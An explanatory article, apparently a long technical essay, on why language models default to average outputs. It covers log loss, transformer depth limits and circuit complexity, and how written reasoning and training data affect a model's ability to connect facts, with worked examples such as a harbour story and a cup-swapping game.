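# Why language models default to average choices, and what written reasoning does about it

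## What an average choice is, and how a language model comes to make one

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. The program writes by choosing one piece, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way, and so do software agents that write code or search the web.

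The resulting prose is usually fluent and often right. But when the right answer depends on an unusual feature of the case, a model often gives the answer that would be right in most similar cases. For example, it may write an ordinary ending for a story whose early chapters prepare a strange one, or give advice that fits most people who might ask the question but not the person who asked it. Such an output is an *average choice*, which suits the typical context but not the actual one. The fault is hard to notice because the output looks fine when read without its context.

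### How a model produces the next word

A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens match words fairly closely, while words in other languages are split more. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a university textbook, gives a German example in which 12 words become 27 tokens.

The model replaces each token with a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vector at every position in the text. Nearly all current models use some version of a design called the transformer. In their chapter on transformers, Jurafsky and Martin say the stack can have from 12 to 96 or more layers.

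Positions exchange information through a mechanism called attention. At each layer, the model computes three more vectors for every position: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, it multiplies that position's query by its own key and the key of each earlier position, which gives a score for each pair. It rescales the scores so that they add up to one, then uses them as weights in a sum of the values. The better a position's key fits the query, the more its value contributes to the sum.

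Attention at each word can draw only on that word and the ones before it. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with two sentences, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too wide." The sentences are still identical at "it", so the vector there can carry information about both the chicken and the road, but it can't reflect which of "tired" or "wide" comes later. Each layer also reads the output of the layer below, so a result that first appears in layer 30 can feed layer 31 but not layer 20.

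A *forward pass* is one run through all the layers. It produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In the textbook's simplified example, which has a vocabulary of four words, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 44% for "all", 33% for "the", 15% for "your" and 8% for "that".

The program then picks a token using these probabilities. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely token. Jurafsky and Martin describe the resulting text as "generic and often quite repetitive", and the same model given the same context produces the same string every time. The usual alternative is sampling, which draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. Lowering a setting called temperature brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 44% to 59%, and 0.1 raises it to 95%, while a very high temperature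 makes the four words almost equally likely. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the next forward pass on the longer text. The basic loop never goes back to change a token.

### What training rewards

Developers begin with *pretraining*. They feed the model huge amounts of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives more probability to the token that came next in the text. The Russian company Yandex used 17.5 trillion tokens for the general pretraining of the model described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). At every position, the model receives the true preceding text, regardless of its earlier predictions, and incurs a separate penalty for its prediction there.

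The penalty is the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, a quarter gives two bits, certainty gives zero, and 1% gives 6.6 bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) interprets the loss as the number of bits needed to write down the right answer in a code based on the model's probabilities, so better predictions give shorter codes.

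A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which doesn't always produce an answer. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model wrote a similar request about gravity. Developers therefore add *instruction tuning*, which is more next-token training on examples of instructions with suitable responses. In the next stage, *preference tuning*, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. The preferred response may not be good. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin reprint, the preferred response falsely claims that Americans call every processed food in a bottle a smoothie.

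The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. The model generates a response, a program checks it, and training makes correct responses more probable. This stage is especially useful for training models to produce *written reasoning*, also known as chain of thought, which is text that comes before the answer. The model generates this reasoning one token at a time, like any other text, and each token joins the context, so later forward passes can attend to it just as they attend to the user's question. Reasoning that stays inside the network, with no intermediate text, is *silent reasoning*. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models reason in several steps, calls it "implicit". Current models generate written reasoning by default on many tasks, but a few years ago users had to elicit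 it with worked examples in the prompt.

### Three things that people call "average"

Complaints that language models are "average" run together three properties that can occur separately. A weather forecaster makes the difference plain.

Suppose it rains in a town on one day in four, and a forecaster announces a 25% chance of rain every morning, whatever the sky looks like. The forecaster is reporting the *marginal distribution*, which is how often each answer is right across all contexts. Over a year the forecasts match the frequency of rain, but they don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella today. That decision requires the *conditional distribution*, which is how often each answer is right given the context at hand.

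A second forecaster announces "dry" every morning because that is the most likely answer under the marginal distribution, and is right on three days out of four. Choosing the most likely answer does harm only when the probabilities don't already reflect today's sky, because in that case the forecaster never predicts rain.

Sameness across many outputs is a separate matter, and can only be seen by comparing them. If a thousand people ask for a poem about the sea and get much the same poem, each poem might still suit the person who asked. For some requests, such as the square root of 4, everyone should get the same answer. Variety is also weak evidence of fit. A forecaster who predicted rain on a randomly chosen quarter of the days would produce varied forecasts that had no connection with the weather.

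Variety is useful when something can check the results. Yandex sampled its model at temperature 1 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. A single attempt solved 60.4% of them, and at least one of eight attempts solved 82.9%. So the model could write a correct program for many problems where it could easily fail on a single attempt.

### Why partial information yields an average

The link between incomplete information and average answers follows from the log loss, and the derivation is short.

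Call the full context x and the right continuation y, and let p(y|x) be the true probability of y in that context. Suppose that the model extracts from x only a summary s. Several different contexts may lead to the same s, and since the model's prediction depends on s alone, it has to give all of them the same probabilities, q(y|s). Its expected loss over those contexts is

−Σₓ P(x|s) Σᵧ p(y|x) log q(y|s),

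where P(x|s) is how often each context lies behind that summary. The prediction q does not vary with x, so one can carry out the sum over x first. That leaves −Σᵧ p̄(y|s) log q(y|s), in which

p̄(y|s) = Σₓ P(x|s) p(y|x).

This p̄ is an average of the true distributions, taken over the contexts that the model cannot tell apart and weighted by how common each of them is. What remains is to find the q that makes the loss smallest. An appendix to *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) contains the needed step: the loss equals the entropy of p̄, which is the uncertainty that would remain for anyone who held s, plus a measure of the distance between p̄ and q (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The distance is never negative and vanishes only when the two are equal. The best prediction is therefore

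q(y|s) = Σₓ P(x|s) p(y|x).

If s contains nothing relevant, the average runs over all contexts and q is the marginal distribution. If s separates every context that matters, q is the conditional distribution. Between these two cases, q is a partial average. The averaging mixes probabilities rather than contents, so a model that gives two endings similar probabilities does not write half of each.

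*Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (Santoso, Fadil and colleagues, 2026) proves a lemma that divides the expected log loss into three parts. The first is the ambiguity of the input itself, which no predictor can remove. The second is the information about the answer y that the input x contains but the summary s leaves out, written I(y; x | s). The third is readout mismatch, the loss that arises when the final step makes poor use of what the summary contains. For a model whose readout is perfect, the loss above the optimum is exactly I(y; x | s).

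What s retains depends on training. Santoso and colleagues compared two ways of training the same network to turn misspelled text into vectors. One method rewarded the network mainly for giving different versions of a text the same vectors, the other for producing vectors from which the clean text could be predicted symbol by symbol. The two sets of vectors scored about the same on a standard geometric measure of richness, but a speech synthesiser trained to read from them got 99% of the words wrong with the first set and 22% with the second. The methods differed in several respects at once and the network was not a chatbot, so the result demonstrates the principle but does not measure how any current model behaves.

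The "summary" is whatever information the forward pass has put into a form that its last step can use. A transformer can still attend to the earlier tokens, so information missing from the summary may still be in the text. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this precise by defining information relative to a predictive family, the set of predictors that somebody is able to run. For example, the product of two very large primes determines both primes, but seeing the product does not help a reader who cannot factor it predict them. Similarly, information in the context that a model cannot work out in the steps available has no effect on its answer.

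Human readers seem to average in the same way. *A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure* (Hahn, Futrell and colleagues, 2022) models a reader who has forgotten some of the earlier words and predicts the next word by averaging over the contexts that might have been there. The formula is the one above with different letters, although memory loss in people and limits in a network have different causes. Consider the opening "the report that the doctor annoyed the patient", which still needs a verb, such as "was surprising". Someone who half remembers it may reconstruct the more common "the report by the doctor annoyed the patient", which needs no further verb. Replacing "report" with "fact" should help, because "that" follows "fact" about 70% of the time and "report" less than 1% of the time. In a reading experiment with 100 native speakers, this change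 shortened the time spent on the final verb by about 166 milliseconds. When people completed such sentences themselves, in English, German and Spanish, they more often supplied the right number of verbs if the simpler variants were improbable.

### A story with two planted facts

In an invented set of stories, a ship approaches a harbour at night. The captain has orders to come in if the lamps on the two headlands are both burning or both dark, and to turn away if only one is burning. Chapter one mentions whether the north lamp is burning, and chapter nine whether the south lamp is. In the last chapter, the ship must either come in (ending X) or turn away (ending Y). Across all such stories, the north lamp burns with probability 0.9 and the south lamp, independently, with probability 0.8.

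The lamps agree with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A model that uses neither fact does best by giving X a probability of 74% in every story, and its average loss is about 0.83 bits. The figures change as follows when the model uses either lamp alone or both together.

| Facts the model uses | Probability it gives to X | Average loss (bits) | Stories it gets right if it takes the likeliest ending |
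|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 74% always | 0.83 | 74% |
| North lamp only | 80% if burning, 20% if dark | 0.72 | 80% |
| South lamp only | 90% if burning, 10% if dark | 0.47 | 90% |
| Both, combined | 100% or 0% | 0 | 100% |

The north lamp alone saves about 0.10 bits and the south lamp alone about 0.36, but together they save 0.83. A model can save the extra 0.37 bits or so only by comparing the lamps. A readout that only adds up separate evidence from each lamp cannot represent whether they agree, even if it has both facts.

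Under greedy decoding, the model that uses neither fact writes X as the ending every time. It is right in 74% of stories and wrong in the 26% where the lamps differ, which are the unusual stories in which the author deliberately planted the facts. Sampling produces X and Y in the correct proportions, 74 to 26, but without regard to the lamps, so it matches the right ending only 62% of the time (0.74² + 0.26²). A higher temperature would make Y more frequent in all stories alike. No decoding rule can make the ending depend on the lamps, because the model assigns the same probabilities whether or not they differ.

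With the same figures, a reward for correct answers favours different behaviour from the log loss. The log loss favours accurate probabilities, 74 and 26 percent. If a training stage instead gives one point for each correct ending and nothing otherwise, a model that uses neither fact scores highest by writing X every time. A grader who checked only the endings would see it score higher than an otherwise identical model that samples its endings, and would see no Y endings.

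If the model had been overconfident and given X a 95% probability in every story, its loss would have risen to about 1.18 bits. The unused facts account for 0.83 bits of that, and the other 0.35 are what Santoso and colleagues call readout mismatch. Input ambiguity adds nothing here, because the full text determines the ending.

Failures of this kind can be almost invisible in the overall training loss. In a story of 2,000 tokens, 0.83 bits at the one deciding token adds only about 0.0004 bits per token to the average. Yandex's engineers found that loss on held-out text poorly predicted how their trial models would rank on benchmarks. They do not trace this to deciding tokens, but the story example shows one way in which two models with nearly equal loss could differ a good deal in the choices that matter to a reader.

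Written reasoning can change the calculation. Suppose that, before the last chapter, the model writes that the north lamp is burning, that the south lamp is dark, and that the two therefore differ. The comparison is now plain text in the context, so the next forward pass only has to read it. The summary then separates the two kinds of story, and the best prediction is Y. This works only if the model looks up the right facts and its final choice depends on what it wrote.

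The summary or the output may fall short for several reasons, sometimes even when the deciding facts are in the text. One possible reason is that a single forward pass has too few steps to find the facts and combine them. Pan and colleagues name the number of layers as the main bottleneck for silent reasoning. Another is that the model never learned to connect the facts because they seldom appeared together in the training text. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) observed small transformers drifting towards the marginal distribution when they failed to learn such links. A third is that preference tuning may shift a model's output towards typical answers, even where its earlier training had given the better answer a fair probability. The last is that the deciding context is missing or overlooked. This risk grows when models, as Jurafsky and Martin note, avoid asking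 clarifying questions and proceed on wrong assumptions about what the user wants.

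## The view that one pass through the model has too few steps

A forward pass has the same number of layers for every question, however hard. If finding the right choice takes more successive steps than those layers can carry out, the result never reaches the summary from which the model predicts, so the model defaults to an average. If this explanation is right, the cause is the transformer's design, and even a perfectly trained model would make average choices on long chains of dependent steps.

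### Steps inside a pass and between passes

Each layer can build only on what lower layers have worked out, so one pass through a model with L layers can fit at most L steps that each depend on the result of the step before. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also starts from this limit. Distance in the text is not an obstacle, since attention can bring information from the first token to the hundred-thousandth in a single layer.

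A longer input doesn't raise the limit on sequential steps. With ten times as many tokens, the model has ten times as many vectors to update and about a hundred times as many pairs to compare, but it updates the vectors in parallel, through the same L layers.

No layer sits above the last one, so its output affects later computation only through the token that the program picks. That token enters the next pass at the bottom, as ordinary text, so layer 1 can start from a result that took all L layers to produce. After T written tokens, up to about T × L layers may have worked on the problem in succession. Later passes can also attend to the internal vectors at earlier positions, but each layer takes input only from the layer below, so this route adds no depth. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so a model that has to pass on more information through its written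 text must write more tokens.

### Five cups, rearranged n times

Put five cups in a row, labelled A to E from the left, with a coin under A. Someone then makes n swaps, and the instructions name places rather than cups. With four swaps, a model that writes down the running arrangement might produce this:

| Instruction | Arrangement afterwards | Place of the coin |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E | 1 |
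| Swap places 1 and 3 | C B A D E | 3 |
| Swap places 2 and 3 | C A B D E | 2 |
| Swap places 3 and 5 | C A E D B | 2 |
| Swap places 1 and 2 | A C E D B | 1 |

To write each line, the model needs only the line above it and one instruction. Later lines are no harder than the first, so a model of modest depth can follow any number of swaps if it writes a new line after each one.

If the user demands the answer immediately, a single pass has to combine all the instructions. Whether "swap places 3 and 5" moves the coin depends on where the earlier swaps have put it, so the pass can't pick out only the swaps that matter. Without the second swap, the coin would end in place 5 instead of place 1. This is a *serial task*, meaning that each step depends on the result of the one before.

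The cups also show how a shortage of steps leads to an average choice. Suppose each swap is drawn at random from the ten possible pairs of places. Four of those pairs include the coin's current place, so one swap leaves the coin where it is with probability 60% and sends it to each of the other places with probability 10%. A model that accounts for every swap but one should therefore give 60% to the place where the coin would be if the missing swap had not moved it. That place is the model's best guess because it would be right most often in similar games. Its probability falls to 40% with two swaps missing and 30% with three. Each further omission halves the distance to 20%, the marginal probability of each of the five places.

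### The circuit class TC⁰

Complexity theorists study limits of this kind with circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which takes in bits and outputs one bit. The size of a circuit is how many gates it has. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through between input and output, so depth measures how many steps must happen in sequence. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n.

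*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines TC⁰ as the class of problems solved by circuit families whose depth is the same for every input length n and whose size grows no faster than some power of n. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Informally, TC⁰ contains the problems that a very large crowd could solve in a fixed number of rounds if everyone can take a vote in each round.

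Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that one pass of a transformer stays inside this class. They assume that the number of layers is fixed and that the numbers inside the model have logarithmic precision, meaning that their length in bits is proportional to log n, where n is the number of tokens in the text. For a text of a million tokens, log n is about 20, and 20 bits are enough to identify any position. Such proofs replace each part of each layer with a small circuit and join the circuits together. Attention takes a weighted average of up to n vectors, which majority gates can compute in constant depth, and a fixed number of constant-depth layers still has constant depth.

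The proof holds for every setting of the weights, so more data or longer training cannot move a model out of TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the transformer's parallel computation and suggest that any equally parallel design will face similar limits. That parallelism also made transformers successful, because it lets developers train them on enormous amounts of text.

Tracking the cups seems to lie outside TC⁰. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) recounts Barrington's 1989 theorem that working out the combined effect of a string of rearrangements of five objects is complete for a class called NC¹. This class contains the problems solved by circuits with two-input gates whose depth grows in proportion to log n. "Complete" means that if TC⁰ contained this one problem, it would contain all of NC¹, and few researchers believe it does. The argument requires at least five cups, because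 with four or fewer the algebra of rearrangements permits a parallel shortcut. Allowing only swaps doesn't make the problem easier in theory, because any rearrangement of five cups can be made with at most four swaps.

### What written steps add

How much a model gains by writing depends on how fast the number of written tokens grows with input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked this out for several growth rates in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

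A model gains little from writing a number of tokens proportional to log n, where n is the input length, and researchers who studied this case could not identify a concrete problem on which so few steps would help. A proof in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) explains why. Suppose the input has 1,024 tokens and the model writes a note of ten binary digits before answering. Only 1,024 such notes are possible, so a circuit can try them all at once, check whether each digit is the one the model would have written, and keep the answer that belongs to the correct note. If the note had 1,024 digits, there would be 2^1024 possible notes, too many to try this way.

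A transformer that writes a number of tokens proportional to n can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only which of finitely many states it is in. The cup game is an automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These positive results assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly generalised normalisation step. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably require too much computation to be practical.

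In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They proved that T written steps let a transformer compute anything a circuit with T gates can. In effect, the model can work through the gates one by one. In 2023, Feng and colleagues had described a modular arithmetic problem that, according to Merrill and Sabharwal, transformers can solve with written reasoning but probably can't solve without it.

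### Which results rest on unproved assumptions

That TC⁰ contains everything one pass can do is a theorem. That the cups lie outside TC⁰ is a conjecture. The same distinction runs through the other results:

| Claim about a transformer of fixed depth | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| One pass with logarithmic precision stays within TC⁰ | Proved |
| One pass with constant precision cannot track five cups for every n | Proved |
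| Written steps can solve some problems that one pass cannot | Proved |
| One pass with logarithmic precision cannot track five cups for every n | Holds if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ |
| One pass with logarithmic precision cannot always tell whether a set of if–then rules is consistent | Holds if TC⁰ and P differ |

Li and colleagues showed that if the number of bits of precision does not grow with the input, a pass falls into a smaller class, AC⁰, which has no majority gates. Mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ does not contain the five-cup problem. But constant precision gives a cruder picture of the transformer. As Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, such a model cannot spread its attention evenly over a text that keeps growing.

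The third row follows from a theorem in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026). The paper proves, without relying on any conjecture, that slightly more writing always makes new problems solvable once the budget is at least n tokens. For instance, some problem can be solved with about n^1.1 written tokens but not with any fixed multiple of n. A single pass can't solve that problem either, because a model that may write n tokens can do whatever a model that writes nothing can. However, the theorem does not show that the cups are such a problem, and the gain may come from the amount of extra computation rather than from doing things in order.

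The conjectures deserve a fresh check because the exponential-time hypothesis, which complexity theorists had used since 1999, was disproved in October 2026. It held that 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI announced the refutation with a computer-checked proof, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discusses in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm is faster than exponential time but far slower than polynomial time. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not settle the conjecture about TC⁰ and NC¹, which is about whether a fixed number of parallel rounds is enough for problems that computers already solve quickly.

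The same advance has produced new lower bounds for circuits, but they are far from proving that the cups problem lies outside TC⁰. Wu and Wang (2026), in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, proved that certain problems in E^NP, a class much larger than NC¹ or P, need slightly more than a linear number of gates. A proof for the cups would have to rule out every constant-depth circuit family of polynomial size. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) calls super-polynomial lower bounds of this kind a central open problem. None of the 40 theoretical computer science headings in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Fortnow's October list of OpenAI's results, concerns that problem. The status of the claims that depend on these conjectures has therefore not changed, but what happened to the exponential-time hypothesis is a reason not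 to treat a widely believed conjecture as proven.

### How far the argument reaches

Small models behave much as the theory suggests. Li and colleagues trained transformers on four tasks, with and without written steps. Theorists believe three of these tasks, including composing rearrangements, are serial. The models needed a great many layers or failed without written steps, but succeeded with them once their depth passed a small threshold.

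It is less clear that the theorems explain failures in ordinary use. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their bound is asymptotic, meaning it applies only once the input length n is large enough. For any fixed length, a wide enough model could in principle store every answer. Five swaps chosen from ten pairs make 100,000 possible sequences, which would fit in a manageable table, but twenty swaps make 10²⁰, which is far too many. The theorems do not give the length at which a particular model should start to fail.

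Many tasks that look serial also have parallel shortcuts. If someone flips a lamp's switch n times, one can tell whether the lamp has changed state by checking whether the number of flips is odd, without following each flip in order. This problem, known as parity, lies in TC⁰, although Pan and colleagues list it among the problems that constant depth rules out.

Training may not find the shortcut. Li and colleagues report that a single layer was enough for parity in their experiments, but Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) report in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that small transformers could not fit even their training examples on parity. They compared seven theories of what transformers can do, including the one based on TC⁰, and found predictions of failure much more reliable than predictions of success. But a prediction of failure can be correct for the wrong reason, and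 they attribute the trouble with parity to the training process.

An even more serious objection is that a little extra depth lets a model handle many more swaps. A model can combine two neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement without knowing where the coin is. In the four-swap example, it could merge the first two swaps and the last two at the same time, and then merge the results. Eight swaps take three rounds of merging, 1,024 take ten, and about a million take twenty. If each round used two layers, 40 layers would be enough for about a million swaps.

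A model can save steps in the same way when it follows a chain of lookups. Suppose each entry in a list points to the next entry to look up. If every position first finds the entry it points to, the next round can jump two links, the one after that four, and so on. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on a k-hop task, in which the model follows such a chain for k links, and the models handled longer inputs than they had seen in training. They also describe a theorem that if a computation takes R rounds of messages between many small machines, a transformer without masking can do it with a number of layers proportional to R.

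So a model with dozens of layers that loses track of the coin after fifteen swaps has not hit the theorem's limit. It may have learned a slower method, such as following the swaps one at a time. Testing models with more layers would help show which method they use. Each added layer should let a model that follows swaps one at a time track a fixed number of extra swaps. If a model merges swaps instead, the number it can track should double with each added round of merging. He and colleagues found that small transformers without written reasoning track longer sequences when they have more layers, which is consistent with both methods.

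Everyday choices rarely involve hundreds of dependent steps. In the harbour story, the model has to find the two lamps, which it can do in parallel, then compare them and choose the ending. That is about three steps, and current models have many times as many layers.

However, a model has fewer usable steps than layers. According to Pan and colleagues, interpretability researchers have found that recalling even one fact can involve several stages in different layers. A question such as "Who is the mother of the singer of this song?" requires two recalls, and the second can't start until the model has identified the singer. Biran and colleagues (2024), whose experiments Pan and colleagues summarise, found that models often failed even on these two-recall questions because they completed the first recall too late, leaving too few layers for the second. Copying the internal result from a later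 layer back into an earlier one and rerunning the computation corrected some of these errors.

### What the view predicts

If the cause is too few steps, errors should increase much more with the number of dependent steps than with the length of the text or the number of facts in it. Writing out the intermediate results should remove the errors, but an equal amount of filler should not, because a model can process filler in parallel. Wrong answers should also lean towards what is usual in similar cases, as they do when a model misses some of the swaps.

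If a model answers better after writing out its reasoning, that is only weak evidence that one pass has too few steps. Writing also repeats distant facts close to the answer, and may lead the model back to forms of reasoning from its training. A better test is to keep the text the same and change only the question. After a list of twenty swaps, an experimenter can ask where the coin was after the third swap or where it is after the last. If a large model fails on the third, its problem is something other than depth. If it fails only on the last, the cause could still be too little training on long chains, so the experimenter would need to compare models that had the same training but different numbers of layers.

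## The view that training never taught the connection

The rival to the depth explanation is that models usually have enough layers to connect two facts, but training didn't teach them to. Failing to connect the facts barely raises the training loss when they never occur in the same text, or when the model can predict nearly all of a text without connecting them. An experimenter can test this explanation by keeping the architecture the same and changing only the training data. If depth is the limit, a network with too few layers will fail whatever data it is trained on.

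### A link that no training text contains

Prystawski and colleagues use the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia pages on countries name the capital and pages on cities describe the climate, but a page on a country rarely describes the climate of its capital. A model can therefore learn that Paris is the capital of France and that Paris has an oceanic climate without seeing France linked to that climate in training. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, it can then predict the climate from a mention of the city, as it did in training.

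The effect is easy to calculate for three variables, A, B and C, each of which is 0 or 1. A is 1 half of the time. B copies A with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the opposite value, and C copies B in the same way. Then

P(C=1 | A=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Suppose every training text shows A with B, or B with C, but never A with C. The model can learn both links perfectly. No text requires it to predict C directly after A, so its prediction there doesn't affect the training loss. If the model falls back on the overall frequency of C, it assigns a probability of 0.5 and its loss is 1 bit per question, compared with about 0.68 bits for the correct probability.

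If the model writes down a value for B first, it makes two predictions that it was trained to make, first B and then C given B. Nine times in ten it writes B=1 and then gives C=1 a probability of 0.9. Otherwise it writes B=0 and gives C=1 a probability of 0.1. The average probability of C=1 over many pieces of written reasoning is 0.82, although no single piece gives that value.

Prystawski and colleagues prove a theorem about such chains, of any length, when the training data contain only neighbouring pairs. They add a term to the log loss that pulls every prediction towards the uniform distribution, which gives all values the same probability. For neighbours, the best prediction is then a mixture of the true probability and the uniform one. For variables that never appear together, only the added term applies, so the best direct prediction is uniform. Predicting through the intermediate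 variables preserves part of the true relationship. If the mixture is 80% true probability and 20% uniform, the model learns 0.82 for a link whose true probability is 0.9, and chaining two such links gives 0.82² + 0.18², or about 0.70. The true probability across two links is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, so the chained estimate is too low but much closer than the direct prediction of 0.5.

The proof treats the model as a table of probabilities that cannot generalise from the pairs it has seen to a new one. Real networks can, and they also tend to fall back on the marginal distribution rather than the uniform one, which Prystawski and colleagues leave unexplained. In the example both are 0.5. They come apart if A is 1 in 90% of cases:

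| Value of A | True probability that C=1 | Uniform answer | Marginal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (usual) | 82% | 50% | about 76% |
| 0 (unusual) | 18% | 50% | about 76% |

A model that answers with the marginal, meaning how likely each answer is overall, makes an average choice that is nearly right in usual cases but badly wrong in unusual ones.

### A hundred variables, seen a few at a time

To see whether real transformers behave like this, Prystawski and colleagues built random networks of 100 such variables and kept ten in which some distant variables strongly influenced each other. For each network they generated a million training samples. Each sample listed one variable and its neighbours within a random distance, with about a fifth of them dropped at random. From the 50 most strongly related pairs of non-neighbours, they picked 25 at random and never let both variables in a pair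 appear in the same sample. They then trained a ten-layer transformer from scratch on each network and tested it on those 25 pairs in three ways.

In direct prediction, the model gave the probability of the target immediately. In the guided version, the researchers named the variables between the given variable and the target, and the model filled in their values. In the free version, the model chose which variables to write down until it reached the target. The researchers averaged the results of the guided and free versions over ten runs.

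The model was clearly more accurate with either kind of written steps than when it predicted directly, and its own steps worked about as well as the given ones. Adding the same number of irrelevant variables did not improve accuracy, so the benefit did not come from extra text alone.

The other 25 strongly related pairs, which did appear together in training, serve as a control group. The same network predicted these directly with almost no error (a mean squared error of 0.003 to 0.004), and the pairs that appeared together had been chosen at random. If depth were the obstacle, extra layers should also have narrowed the advantage of written steps, but it was about the same in transformers with 3, 5, 10 and 12 layers. However, the network may store a pair that appeared together as one direct link, without going through the middle variable. The control group therefore shows that right answers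 did not require more layers, but it doesn't show that the network can chain two links without writing out the steps.

Written steps did not help under some conditions. When each sample contained nearly all the variables, direct prediction did about as well as free generation. When the researchers grouped the variables according to an unrelated network, the model rarely saw strongly linked variables together, so it had no reliable links to chain. Even with good training data, one or two runs of written steps did worse than direct prediction, because one unlucky value for an intermediate variable could spoil the answer.

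Direct answers were closest to the marginal with the unrelated grouping, where their mean squared distance from it was only 0.02 to 0.03. With the right grouping, the distance was about 0.12. Those models' direct answers were still less accurate than their stepwise ones, but they were not close to the marginal. The experiment therefore links marginal answers most strongly to models that have learned little about how the variables are related.

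### Guessing the first branch

Training can also fail to teach a connection when every relevant fact is in the same text. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrates this with a puzzle called the star graph, in which several arms of equal length run out from a centre. The prompt lists all the links in random order and names the centre and the end of one arm. The model has to write the path between them.

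If the two arms are 7–12–4–9 and 7–3–15–8 and the goal is 8, the right path is 7, 3, 15, 8. To choose 3 over 12, the model must trace the arm backwards from 8 to 15 to 3 before it writes its first step.

During training, however, the model's input already includes the 3 when it has to predict 15, and only one link leads onwards from 3. It can predict each node after the first branch by looking up a single link, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues.

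Once the model has learned the cheat, it can learn nothing more from the later nodes, only from the first branch. A method that traces most of the arm correctly but makes one mistake does no better there than a random guess, so training gives the model no signal that it is getting closer. The model ends up giving each of the d arms a probability of 1/d. With five arms, its loss is about 2.3 bits at the first branch and almost zero on the rest of the path. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) adds that, once the cheat is perfect, finding the right path is at least as hard to learn as parity, the light-switch problem on which small transformers have a mixed record.

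Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 examples per type of graph. The models fitted the training examples but scored about 1/d on new graphs of the same shape. When the researchers forced the models to start down a random arm, the models nearly always followed it to its end, whether or not that end was the goal.

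This differs from the familiar complaint that small errors accumulate as a model writes. An error rate of 1% per token ruins about 87% of 200-token answers, but a program that checks the text and backtracks could repair some of them. In the star graph, however, the model has never learned which branch is right.

Several changes to training repair the failure. The simplest is to have the model write the path backwards from the goal, so that every step is a single lookup. Even models trained from scratch then solve the task, but they no longer have to look ahead, so their success is weak evidence about depth. *Teacherless* training is more informative. It replaces the correct path in the input with identical dummy tokens, so the model must predict every node from the graph alone. On most graphs the models could not fit even their training examples, but on some easier ones they learned to find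 the right first branch in new graphs. This shows that those networks had enough layers to trace the arm without writing out the steps.

*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compared training objectives for eight-layer transformers. On graphs with five arms and a path length of five, ordinary training and training to predict several tokens at once both failed. A model that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved every test graph. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept the ordinary objective but added a subgoal to the training text, placing a node from later in the path before the path begins. The trained model could then write useful subgoals itself on some longer graphs.

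Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes that the cheat is the root cause of the failure. Small eight-layer transformers could learn the task by ordinary next-token training, with the cheat still available, if the training examples were varied by naming any node of the arm as the goal instead of always the last one, mixing arms of different lengths, or using certain branching trees. Some of these examples need only one or two backward steps, so the model can learn them first and build on them. On this account, the original task is hard because its examples are so uniform that none are easier to start from. None of the changes kept working as the graphs grew, but Frydenlund still attributes the failure to the training data rather than the number of layers.

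### Choosing the set-up to suit an ending

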